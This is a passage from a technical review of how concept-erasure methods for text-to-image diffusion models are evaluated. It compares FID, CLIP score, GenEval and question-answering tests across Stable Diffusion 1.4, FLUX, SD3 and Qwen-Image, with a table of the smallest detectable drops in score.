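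Kumar and colleagues attribute the higher FID to training on generated pictures, which differ from COCO's photographs. This is plausible, especially as the reward came from a model of human preference, which may favour pictures more polished than ordinary snapshots. But the rise could also reflect a loss of variety, which GenEval doesn't measure. Reporting the two terms of FID separately would give a first indication of which explanation is right, because one measures the shift in average features and the other the change in their spread.

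They also argue that earlier methods often achieve a low FID by reducing variety, smoothing textures or moving towards simpler pictures that resemble the test set. Moving towards the test set would lower FID, but reducing variety would normally raise it through the second term. Their table also does not support the claim, because none of the earlier methods in it has a lower FID than the base model.

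### What papers on newer models report

FID and CLIP score are still the usual tests of preservation for FLUX and similar models. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) and *Z-Erase* (2026) report both, and *Z-Erase* adds a user study that covers preservation of unrelated content. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a CLIP score 0.01% above that of FLUX.1-dev, which is far too small a difference to show that the model kept its abilities. For generators that need only a few steps, *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses CLIP score and LPIPS, which measures how different two images look.

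Other papers check whether the model can still generate particular things. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* uses classifiers, and its method kept 67% accuracy on other styles and 93% on objects after removing styles from Stable Diffusion 3.5. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) shows sample pictures of other objects from FLUX. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), which mainly tests Stable Diffusion 1.4, counts the pictures that no longer contain a recognisable person.

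Question-answering tests come closer to measuring composition. *Mosaic* (2026) uses selective alignment, with Qwen3-VL as the judge, to check whether an image still shows the things in its prompt other than the erased concept. *EraseFlow* uses Gecko questions to score whether a target such as the Nike logo is gone and whether everything else remains. Yoon and colleagues' TIFA scores for SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3 are among the few such results for a newer base model. GenEval or T2I-CompBench++ scores for an erased version of FLUX seem to be even rarer, if anyone has published them.

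Designers of erasure methods have begun trying to preserve composition. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the encoded prompt during the early denoising steps, when layout and attribute binding take shape. The adjustment is meant to keep each remaining adjective tied to its noun after the target concept is removed. GenEval's attribute-binding task would directly test whether it does.

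Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 cannot replace tests on newer models, because the same method can behave very differently on them. When ConceptPrune, a method that removes selected weights, was used to erase nudity, the CLIP score on COCO rose slightly to 25.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but fell from 25.4 to 15.3 for Stable Diffusion 3. UCE, one of the least damaging methods on version 1.4, lowered FLUX.1-dev's CLIP score from 30.9 to 24.6 in results that *Differential Vector Erasure* reproduces from an earlier paper. Each method has to be adapted to the newer model's design, and the adaptation may have caused these drops.

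Newer models would also make compositional damage easier to measure. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) collects GenEval scores for unmodified generators. The table below shows three of these generators alongside Koma and colleagues' scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column uses the earlier calculation to give the smallest fall that a test with 400 pictures would have an 80% chance of detecting.

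| Base model | Two objects | Counting | Position | Share of position score a model must lose for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35% | 28% | 3% | about 80% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81% | 79% | 20% | about 36% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 94% | 72% | 33% | about 27% |
| Qwen-Image | 92% | 89% | 76% | about 12% |

An erasure method could halve Stable Diffusion 1.4's ability to place objects, and the loss would not show clearly in GenEval's position score. On the other three models, a loss of that size would be easy to detect. GenEval's detector makes more mistakes on pictures from newer models, so researchers should have people check a sample from both the base model and the erased one.
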